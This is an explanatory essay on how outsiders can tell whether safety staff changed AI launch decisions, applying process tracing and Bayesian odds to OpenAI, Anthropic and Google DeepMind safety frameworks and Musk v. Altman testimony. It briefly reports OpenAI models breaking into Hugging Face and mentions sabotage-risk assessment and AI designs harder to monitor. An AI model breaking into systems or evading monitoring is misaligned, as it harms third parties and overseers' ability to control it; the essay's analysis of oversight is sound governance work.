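# Transparency mechanisms that could make AI launch decisions attributable

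## What it takes to show that someone changed an AI launch

A launch decision is a company's choice about whether to release an AI model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It includes the choice to put a model into wide use inside the company. The leading developers of large AI models employ safety staff, who test models for dangerous abilities and advise on how to contain them. When a launch slips by two weeks or a feature is missing on the day, the reason may be safety staff, but it may equally be a software fault or a shortage of chips. People outside the company usually see only the new date.

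A launch change is a difference between the launch a company planned and the one it carried out, such as a delay, an added safeguard or a narrower release. Attribution is a justified finding that a named person, team or rule caused a launch change. Legislators need it to judge how far internal checks can replace external ones. Researchers considering a safety job at a developer want to know whether people in that job change anything, and the company's directors have reason to ask the same.

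Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event that nobody can rerun, using documents and testimony from people with something to gain. Their methods carry over to AI launches fairly well, provided the claim about influence is precise enough to test.

### Who decides on a launch

Companies differ in the names and powers of their committees, but a model usually goes through the same stages before launch. Technical teams run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or whether users can persuade it to ignore its safeguards. The teams then write up their findings, often under time pressure and with caveats about how much the tests could detect.

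An advisory group of senior staff then reads the findings and recommends launching, launching with an extra safeguard, running more tests or waiting. Executives make the decision, considering the recommendation along with the state of the product, the supply of computing power, the lawyers' view, the sales plan and competitors' announcements. The board of directors, or one of its committees, may oversee the process. Some boards can stop a launch, while others receive a summary afterward.

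Much also happens outside this route. A researcher who finds a flaw may message an engineer, who fixes it within days, and no committee hears of it. The decision record is what remains in writing. It consists of the internal documents that show who recommended what and when, who decided, and why, and outsiders almost never see it.

### Four links between a finding and a launch

To show that safety staff changed a launch by the official route, an investigator has to establish four things:

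1. A finding existed. Someone had a result or a reasoned concern about this model.
2. Staff passed it on as a recommendation, in a form that asked for something.
3. The decision-maker relied on it when deciding.
4. The launch changed as a result, and would otherwise have gone ahead as planned.

Any of the four can be missing even when the others are well supported. A company may delay a model although no test found a problem. A team may find a serious flaw, but a manager may leave it in an appendix, so nobody asks the executives to do anything. A chief executive may receive a recommendation the day after postponing the launch because the servers were not ready. And an executive may sincerely accept advice to add a filter that the product team had already planned, so the executive relies on the advice but the launch does not change.

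Findings and recommendations leave documents behind. It is harder to show that an executive relied on them, because that depends on the executive's reasons, and the reason written down may be the most presentable of several. It is harder still to show that a person or team had counterfactual influence, because that requires showing that the launch would have gone differently without them.

Each link in the chain adds doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider is 95% sure a finding existed. If it did, the outsider is 90% sure that staff turned it into a recommendation. If they did, the outsider is 70% sure that the executive relied on it, and if so, 70% sure that the launch would otherwise have gone ahead unchanged. The probability that every link holds is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 42%. An outsider can therefore be nearly certain of the early links and still be more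 likely wrong than right about attribution. Most of what companies publish concerns findings, which are only the first link.

### Influence that leaves no launch change

The four links fit a dispute over one launch, but safety staff can also influence launches through rules. If they persuaded the company two years ago to require a certain test before every release, and that test now delays a model by ten days, the rule caused the delay. It is fairly easy to attribute the delay to the rule, but if the people who wrote the rule have since left, it would be a mistake to attribute the delay to anyone now on the safety team.

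Influence through culture and anticipation is less visible. A product manager who has seen two proposals rejected will not write a third of the same kind. The risky plan never exists, so there is no difference between plan and outcome to explain. The number of blocked launches is therefore a poor measure of a safety team's power. A team that never blocks a launch may be ignored, or others may have learned to meet its objections in advance.

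Safety concerns can also shape the launch plan. The Sun Journal published an OpenAI representative's account of how the company tested GPT-4o, which it released in 2024. According to the account, the representative realized that time for testing would be tight and spoke in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed on a "fallback plan". If the account is right, worry about the tests shaped the launch plan before the results came in, and an outsider would have missed this by comparing only the announced and actual launch dates. The account also came from the company while its safety testing was under criticism.

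A delay can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the safety team recommends a delay of two weeks, and the data centre that will serve the model also needs two more weeks. By the counterfactual standard, neither caused the delay, because removing either one would leave the launch date unchanged. Yet the chief executive could truthfully tell the safety team that its advice was reason enough to wait. Companies and journalists both confuse "safety concerns were sufficient for the delay" with "without the safety team there would have been no delay", which is a separate claim.

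Details can sometimes distinguish between competing explanations. If the data centre was ready after ten days and the model launched after fourteen, a chip shortage cannot explain the last four days. It also cannot explain why the model shipped with a new filter for questions about pathogens. Specific changes to safeguards are therefore better evidence for attribution than delays, which have many possible causes and don't show which one was responsible.

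### Rival explanations and who gains from them

For any delay, an investigator should have at least five rivals to the safety explanation in view.

| Rival explanation | What it would tend to leave behind | Why people confuse it with safety influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished product | Open bug reports, failed quality tests | A model that ignores instructions is both a poor product and a hazard |
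| Lack of computing power | Capacity plans, waiting lists, usage limits at launch | Safety tests also need computing power, so a shortage can delay them |
| Legal advice | Memos that lawyers keep confidential | Lawyers may cite the same danger as the safety team |
| Competitors' timing | A new date soon after a rival's announcement | A company can use the extra days for tests and then mention the tests |
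| Publicity | Communications plans, a wish to avoid a bad news week | A scandal about harm makes caution and image point the same way |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that an investigator should compare a hypothesis with named, concrete alternatives rather than with its bare negation. The negation has no definite implications until someone specifies which alternatives it covers. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other plausible killer is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other plausible killer is a stranger to A.

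Rival explanations can also be true together. Fairfield and Charman handle this by treating each mixture as a separate hypothesis. To explain why presidents broke their campaign promises on trade policy, they list five: mainly to serve voters, mainly for private gain, and three blends in between. For a launch delay, the hypotheses could range from "safety advice alone" to "computing shortage alone", with mixtures in between such as "both, and either would have sufficed". The labels need care, since "mainly" and "partly" are vague, but separating the hypotheses makes people say which one they are defending.

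The companies and staff who supply the evidence have an interest in what it shows. A company has reason to blame a delay on caution rather than a shortage of servers, because caution makes it look better and helps it with regulators and recruits. But it may also have reason to understate the role of safety staff, since saying that they stopped a model means admitting the model was dangerous, which invites questions about liability and about earlier models that nobody stopped. Staff may exaggerate their influence to justify their budget or their decision to work at the company, or understate it out of loyalty, because of confidentiality agreements, or for fear of losing their jobs.

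A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how that last motive can make the evidence harder to interpret. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety and said that an internal investigation had found a significant breach, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). It also responded to the claim that safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whoever is right, if staff think that talking may cost them their jobs, their silence about a launch is very weak evidence that they had no part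 in changing it.

### Four tests from process tracing

Process tracing is a social science method for explaining a single case by looking for evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) builds on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett to sort such evidence into four tests. The tests are defined by whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

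| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | Example for "safety staff caused the delay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The launch announcement thanks the safety team for its care |
| Hoop | Still in the running; rivals somewhat weaker | Out | Safety staff raised the matter before the executives moved the date |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed; rivals much weaker | Somewhat weaker, still possible | A message in which the chief executive moves the date and gives the team's finding as the reason |
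| Doubly decisive | Confirmed; rivals out | Out | The same message, plus sign-offs from the product, computing, legal and communications teams for the original date |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, dies of a blow to the head. The stable dog did nothing that night, which is only a straw in the wind hinting that the visitor was someone the dog knew, perhaps Straker himself. Someone also hid opium in a stable boy's curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have done so. The curry is therefore a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in that household, and a hoop test that the outside suspect, Simpson, fails.

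Holmes concludes largely by elimination that the horse killed Straker. The direct evidence against the horse comes from a few straw-in-the-wind tests, but hoop tests have ruled out the other two suspects. Collier notes that single doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, and that investigators usually have to combine several weaker tests in this way to get the same result. The method is attractive for launches because an investigator with access could check the servers, the bug list and the legal sign-off one by one. But it requires the investigator to list every possible cause and rule out the others, and outsiders can seldom rule out even one.

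The strength of a test depends on background knowledge. Straker was carrying an odd surgical knife. Collier writes that the knife is a smoking gun for Straker's plan to harm the horse if such knives are extraordinary, but only a straw in the wind if they are merely unusual. A memo in which safety staff ask for a two-week delay is ambiguous in the same way. It is striking if the team asks for a delay once in three years. If the team asks before every launch, a launch will eventually slip for some other reason, and the memo could be wrongly credited with the delay.

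In a 2019 addendum, Collier points readers to Sherry Zaks's work on rival explanations that are not mutually exclusive, which applies directly to delays with several causes. He also points to Bayesian tools, which replace the tests' yes-or-no properties with degrees. Fairfield and Charman regard the four categories as unnecessary because confirmation is always a matter of degree. The category names are still useful for discussing evidence, but some arithmetic helps when a case has three or four conflicting clues.

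### The same reasoning in numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. Write H for the hypothesis, R for its rival and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

The left side is the odds of H against R after considering the evidence. The first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

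To estimate the ratio, the investigator asks how likely the evidence would be if H were true and how likely it would be if R were true. When the evidence is something a person said, Fairfield and Charman advise treating it as "source S stated X", without assuming that X is true. If a company credits its safety team, for example, the evidence is that the company chose to do so, and the investigator asks how likely that choice would be under H and under R, given the company's interests. Likewise, when a company voluntarily releases a memo, the evidence is that it chose to release that memo, and it may have withheld others.

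This example and its numbers are invented. A company launches a model two weeks late. The hypothesis is that safety staff caused the delay, meaning that the model would have launched on time without them. An outsider initially gives this a 30% probability, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The outsider then receives three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if safety staff caused the delay | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
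|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 30% |
| The company publicly credits safety | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 36% |
| A dated recommendation to delay, from before the decision | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 80% |
| Records of a computing shortage in those weeks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 62% |

The public statement raises the outsider's odds only from 0.43 to 0.57, because a company short of servers might well have issued it too. The recommendation raises them the most, to 4. The shortage then lowers them to 1.6, a probability of 62%, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a shortage and a safety objection can occur in the same fortnight.

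Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. This means that once the outsider supposes that safety staff did cause the delay, or that they did not, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change how likely the others are. If the pieces are not independent, the outsider must judge each new one in light of the earlier ones. Suppose the communications team wrote the public statement by paraphrasing the recommendation. Anyone who has read the recommendation would then expect the statement whether or not safety staff caused the delay, so the statement's ratio falls to 1 and the final figure drops from 62% to 55%. Fairfield and Charman stress that this kind of dependence concerns what one piece of evidence leads a person to expect of another, so looking for "independent sources" does not remove it.

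The 0.1 is the most doubtful figure in the table. It means that when safety staff did not cause a delay, a recommendation like this one would still appear one time in ten. For a team that objects before half of all launches, 0.5 would be more accurate. The ratio then falls from 7 to 1.4, and the outsider's final probability that safety staff caused the delay is 24%. So to interpret one memo, an outsider needs to know how often the team writes such memos, including before launches that went ahead on time.

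The 0.5 for the computing shortage is an average over rival explanations. Suppose a shortage is the cause in 40% of the cases where safety staff are not, and that it leaves records in 95% of those cases. Suppose such records also turn up 20% of the time when some other rival is the cause. The average is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. Someone who thinks legal trouble is the more likely rival would get a lower average, and the shortage records would then count less against the safety hypothesis.

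The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original three ratios, an outsider who starts at 10% ends at 29%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 79%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that investigators can publish the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. They also propose a logarithmic scale, like the decibel scale for sound, on which a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest about 30 decibels as the threshold for decisive evidence in qualitative research. The recommendation in the example comes to about 8.5 decibels, and the three pieces of evidence together come to less than 6.

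The second digit of these results means little, because assigning numbers to qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", as Fairfield and Charman warn. But the arithmetic is good for finding where people disagree. Two people who differ over whether safety staff delayed a model may find that they agree about the memo and disagree only about how often the team asks for delays, which the company could check in its files.

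### What outsiders rely on now

The public currently learns about launch decisions mostly from company statements, former employees, leaks to journalists and, occasionally, court cases. Leaks can include real documents, but readers often do not know who supplied them or why. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that they were not the source of a leak behind an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, that they do not know who was, and that the article damaged their own work on the subject. Outsiders cannot apply the "source S stated X" rule to such an article because they do not know who the source is.

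Court evidence is better in this respect. Witnesses are named and testify under penalty of perjury, opposing lawyers question them, and each side can compel the other to hand over documents. The most useful example so far comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's change from a charity to a business. The case was tried in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

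Mira Murati testified in a video deposition that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

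This is unusually good evidence for a narrow claim, that a review took place because one executive insisted on it. Murati had first-hand knowledge, and she named a second person who could contradict her. But the four links come after the review, and Peters' report of the testimony does not cover what the board found, whether it recommended anything, whether anyone relied on its advice or whether the launch changed. Murati was also the chief technology officer, so even the review counts as her influence and is little evidence of the influence of safety staff. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

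In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a conflicting account. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was there to say what the facts would mean if the lawyers proved them, so his answer is not evidence of whether a review happened. A reader who saw only that exchange could easily conclude that an expert had confirmed a release without review.

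Repeated reports can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, tells the same story but cites Peters's report in The Verge for it, so the two articles are one piece of evidence. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo. Her testimony is stronger evidence than a second article, but how much stronger depends on whether she knew of the episode independently or heard about it from Murati.

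The witnesses and parties had their own interests. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Musk stood to gain from hindering a competitor to his own AI company, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out. Their interests don't make the testimony false, and a witness who lies under oath runs a risk that an anonymous source does not. But those interests do lower the likelihood ratio somewhat, because a rival is more likely than a friend to give an unflattering account of Altman.

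Documents might have made up for that. The trial brought out private texts, emails and journals, but two weeks in, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking gun had emerged from them. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that the case, like many trials, depended on whom the jurors believed. She had also warned the lawyers against getting "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Neither side had much reason to reconstruct how a particular model passed its review, because Musk's claims did not depend on it. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That outcome neither confirmed nor refuted Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo's review.

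Litigation also brings very few launches to light, and does so late. Murati left OpenAI in 2024, but the public did not hear her account until May 2026. The launches that become public this way tend to be those that contributed to a larger dispute. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Nobody has a reason to sue over a launch that safety staff improved without a fight, so court files will show too many failures of the process relative to its ordinary successes.

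For GPT-4 Turbo, three documents would provide most of the evidence needed to show whether the deployment safety board's review changed the launch: the release plan from before the review, the board's dated conclusions, and the release plan from after the review. If the two plans are identical, the review changed nothing about that launch. If they differ, the investigator can ask the product, computing and legal teams whether they had also wanted that specific change.

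## Capability and risk reports under company safety frameworks

The release plans and board conclusions that would explain GPT-4 Turbo's launch are internal documents, and companies write such documents largely because their own rules require them. The leading developers publish those rules as safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and respond to the results. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

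California and the European Union now expect large developers to have a safety framework, but companies write their own and revise them often. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. An investigator trying to explain a launch has to work from the version in force on the day of the decision.

### Anthropic: two officers decide

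In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal document. It used a capability report to explain its reasoning on whether a model was far enough below the capability thresholds, and a safeguards report to explain its reasoning on whether the model's protections met the required standard. Each report covered a specific model and requirement, so a reader could match it to a launch.

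Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, moved the main argument into risk reports, in which a developer argues how dangerous its models are, given their abilities and safeguards. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) called its May 2025 safeguards report a prototype for the new format. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

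Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment and further development.
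4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board.

So the board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, but the officer and the chief executive make the final decision together. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer alone can block a launch.

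The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little danger given the danger other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. A refusal would be easy to attribute because the policy requires consent from two identifiable bodies. However, somebody first has to conclude that the argument plays a "major role", and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties. Anthropic also hasn't committed to publishing how the board or the trustees voted.

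The trust gained separate powers over outside review in version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026. It can request a public or private review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Without a request from the trust, Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. These powers help the trust check findings, but they give it no vote on a launch except in marginal-risk cases.

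Anthropic publishes a redacted version of the report and discloses where it has made redactions. At least 200 employees see the full text, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with few redactions. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text, so fewer people could now notice if a public account leaves something out.

The comments from step 2 are the most useful part of this process for attribution because they show who objected, and to what, before the officers decided. Anthropic sends them to the board and the trust but does not have to publish them. About once a year, a third-party reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the comments reached the chief executive before the decision, which is a hoop test for influence. The reviewer's remit covers only procedure, so it does not include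 assessing whether the comments changed the chief executive's mind.

Risk reports also correspond poorly to individual launches. Anthropic does not issue one for every model, and each describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The company must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. If Anthropic starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable, which is closer to what an investigator needs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment.

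### OpenAI: an advisory group recommends and leadership decides

OpenAI puts a separate body between its technical staff and the decision-maker. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical for models that could open new ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

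OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders from several departments, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and company leadership then makes the final decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, fills this leadership role and may accept the remaining risk and go ahead against the group's advice.

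In one respect, this arrangement is better for attribution than Anthropic's, because a named group makes a separate, dated recommendation that an investigator can compare with the decision that followed. If leadership had approved a launch without a filter, the group then asked for one, and the model launched with it, that would be good evidence of the group's influence. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's advice and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company has also promised to publish its reasoning for deploying a model, but not the group's recommendation. An outsider who reads only the published reasoning cannot tell whether the group agreed with leadership or was overruled.

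The board sits above leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review those decisions, and in September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. Comparing launches before and after his arrival would not isolate his effect, because too much else changed at about the same time.

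On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI now becomes more cautious about launches, the reason could be the new committee member, the new rules, the more dangerous model or the embarrassment of the breach.

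OpenAI's head of safety was also reportedly leaving in July as part of a reorganization, with an executive in charge of both research and safety to take over (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The combined job matters for attribution even if the team survived. When one executive speaks for both research and safety, a record that "the head of safety recommended a delay" no longer shows whether the reason was safety or an unfinished product.

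### Google DeepMind: approval of a safety case

Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds critical capability levels. Staff run early-warning evaluations designed to show when a model is approaching a threshold. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Version 3, published in September 2025, allows general release only after what Google calls the appropriate corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. It also extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with certain abilities, such as greatly speeding up AI research.

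On paper, the body that reviews the case can stop the launch by withholding approval, but "appropriate" doesn't specify which body that is. An earlier version, from February 2025, listed three councils as examples, two inside Google DeepMind and one at Google. An outsider who learns that a launch went through review therefore doesn't know whose approval it needed, or whether safety specialists were a majority of those who gave it. Google has published reports on how particular models performed against the levels, and these are evidence that a finding existed. The safety cases and the councils' discussions mostly stay inside the company.

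| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Internal subject experts | Technical staff | Technical staff, as a safety case |
| Who reviews it | Other staff and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Who recommends | No separate body | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designate | The same governance body, for the safety case |
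| Who else may block | Board and trust, if the case rests on marginal risk | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Not specified |
| What outsiders seldom see | Internal comments | The group's recommendation | The safety case and the discussion of it |

### What a binding threshold does for attribution

A threshold is binding if crossing it obliges the company to add particular safeguards or hold the model back, and discretionary if crossing it leaves the company to weigh the risks and benefits and decide what to do. The difference matters for the last two of the four links, which are the decision-maker's reliance on the finding and the resulting change to the launch.

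With a binding threshold, much of the evidence for those links is public before the launch, because the company has written down what it will do if a certain finding comes in. If the finding comes in and the company does exactly that, the rule is a likely reason, and it is a better explanation than a rival explanation that would have produced some other change. In the earlier invented example, the last two links stood at 70% each and attribution at 42%. If a binding rule raised those two links to 95% and 90%, attribution would rise to 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 73%, even though the outsider would have learned nothing new about anyone's private reasons.

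If a threshold is discretionary, a company could respond to the same finding by delaying the launch, adding a filter or launching unchanged, and still comply with its policy. To find out why executives chose one of these, an investigator needs the internal comments, the recommendation and the plan as it stood before they decided.

Even under a binding rule, someone has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and how much credit that person deserves depends on how clear the threshold is. If the threshold were a test score of 80 and the model scored 95, any competent assessor would reach the same conclusion, and the credit would belong to whoever put the rule in place. If the tests are ambiguous, a different assessor might have let the model through, so the person who refused may have made a considerable difference to the outcome. Identifying that person also requires the internal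 record.

Most real thresholds combine a binding rule with judgement. A model that reaches OpenAI's High level must have safeguards before deployment, but leadership judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider could attribute the existence of safeguards to the rule, but would know very little about why OpenAI chose those particular safeguards or who found them strong enough.

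### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first model to launch with the set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model.

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 2.0, the policy had also required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but under the policy it was enough that the company could no longer rule this out, as it had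 for previous models.

There is strong evidence that the rule led to these safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-3 long before this model existed, so it could not have written the standard to fit a decision it had already made, and the protections in place on release day were those the standard called for. Of the usual alternative explanations, a shortage of computing power cannot explain the classifiers, because running them takes more computing power. An unfinished product cannot explain them either, and competition for customers would, if anything, have been a reason for fewer refusals. Legal advice and concern for the company's image are harder to rule out, because a lawyer might also want a filter on questions about pathogens.

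Anthropic itself credits the policy, writing in its February 2026 post that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers in order to comply with ASL-3. The company has an interest in praising its own policy, so this adds only a little to the evidence from the timing and the match between the rule and the safeguards. The claim is somewhat more credible because the same post listed the policy's failures and explained why the company was abandoning parts of it.

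The case is weaker for individual people. Because the test results were ambiguous, someone's refusal to call the model safe enough may have been decisive, but the public account does not identify that person. It also does not include a launch plan from before the assessment. If Anthropic had intended for months to launch with ASL-3, the finding in May did not change the plan, and the rule had its effect much earlier, when engineers began building classifiers they expected to need.

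On 14 May, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the policy. The old security standard did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. According to Anthropic's changelog, the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and the few employees able to steal one did not add much to it. That may well be right, but a requirement binds a company less tightly if the company can amend it a week before having to meet it. The decision record should show whether Claude Opus 4 would have met the old standard, and whether the security staff proposed the change or opposed it.

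### A threshold that turned into a judgement

Anthropic has handled its threshold for automated AI research differently from its weapons threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed the research threshold, the company had to make an affirmative case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then, those assessments drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

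An outsider can fairly safely attribute that report to the earlier promise, but the judgement that the model was below the threshold is much harder to attribute. When assessors can reasonably disagree, the outcome may depend, even without bad faith, on who does the assessment, how they weigh the evidence and whether an executive makes a preference known.

Under version 3.0, released two weeks later, crossing the threshold no longer stops a launch by itself. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do in that case, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports. A separate column lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

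The definition has also changed. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise see, and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

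To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. This is a counterfactual question, like whether a launch would have gone ahead without the safety team, and experts with good data can disagree about the answer. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July, and conceded in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

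The judgements that followed came close together and at first seemed to conflict. Anthropic's August risk report put the company below the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. A day earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July were over the threshold.

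On 10 November, Anthropic amended its stock market prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced the wording through three versions of the filing. The company based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, it had published a system card judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

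It is unclear who or what changed Anthropic's position between August and November. Safety staff may have brought new data. METR's criticism may have persuaded the executives, or at least made the old position uncomfortable to defend. Lawyers are an unusually strong candidate, because a company that understates a known risk in a prospectus can face claims from investors. Progress may also have sped up so clearly that everyone inside the company agreed. The risk of such claims makes the prospectus good evidence that Anthropic made the determination, but the document is close to useless for choosing among these explanations. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

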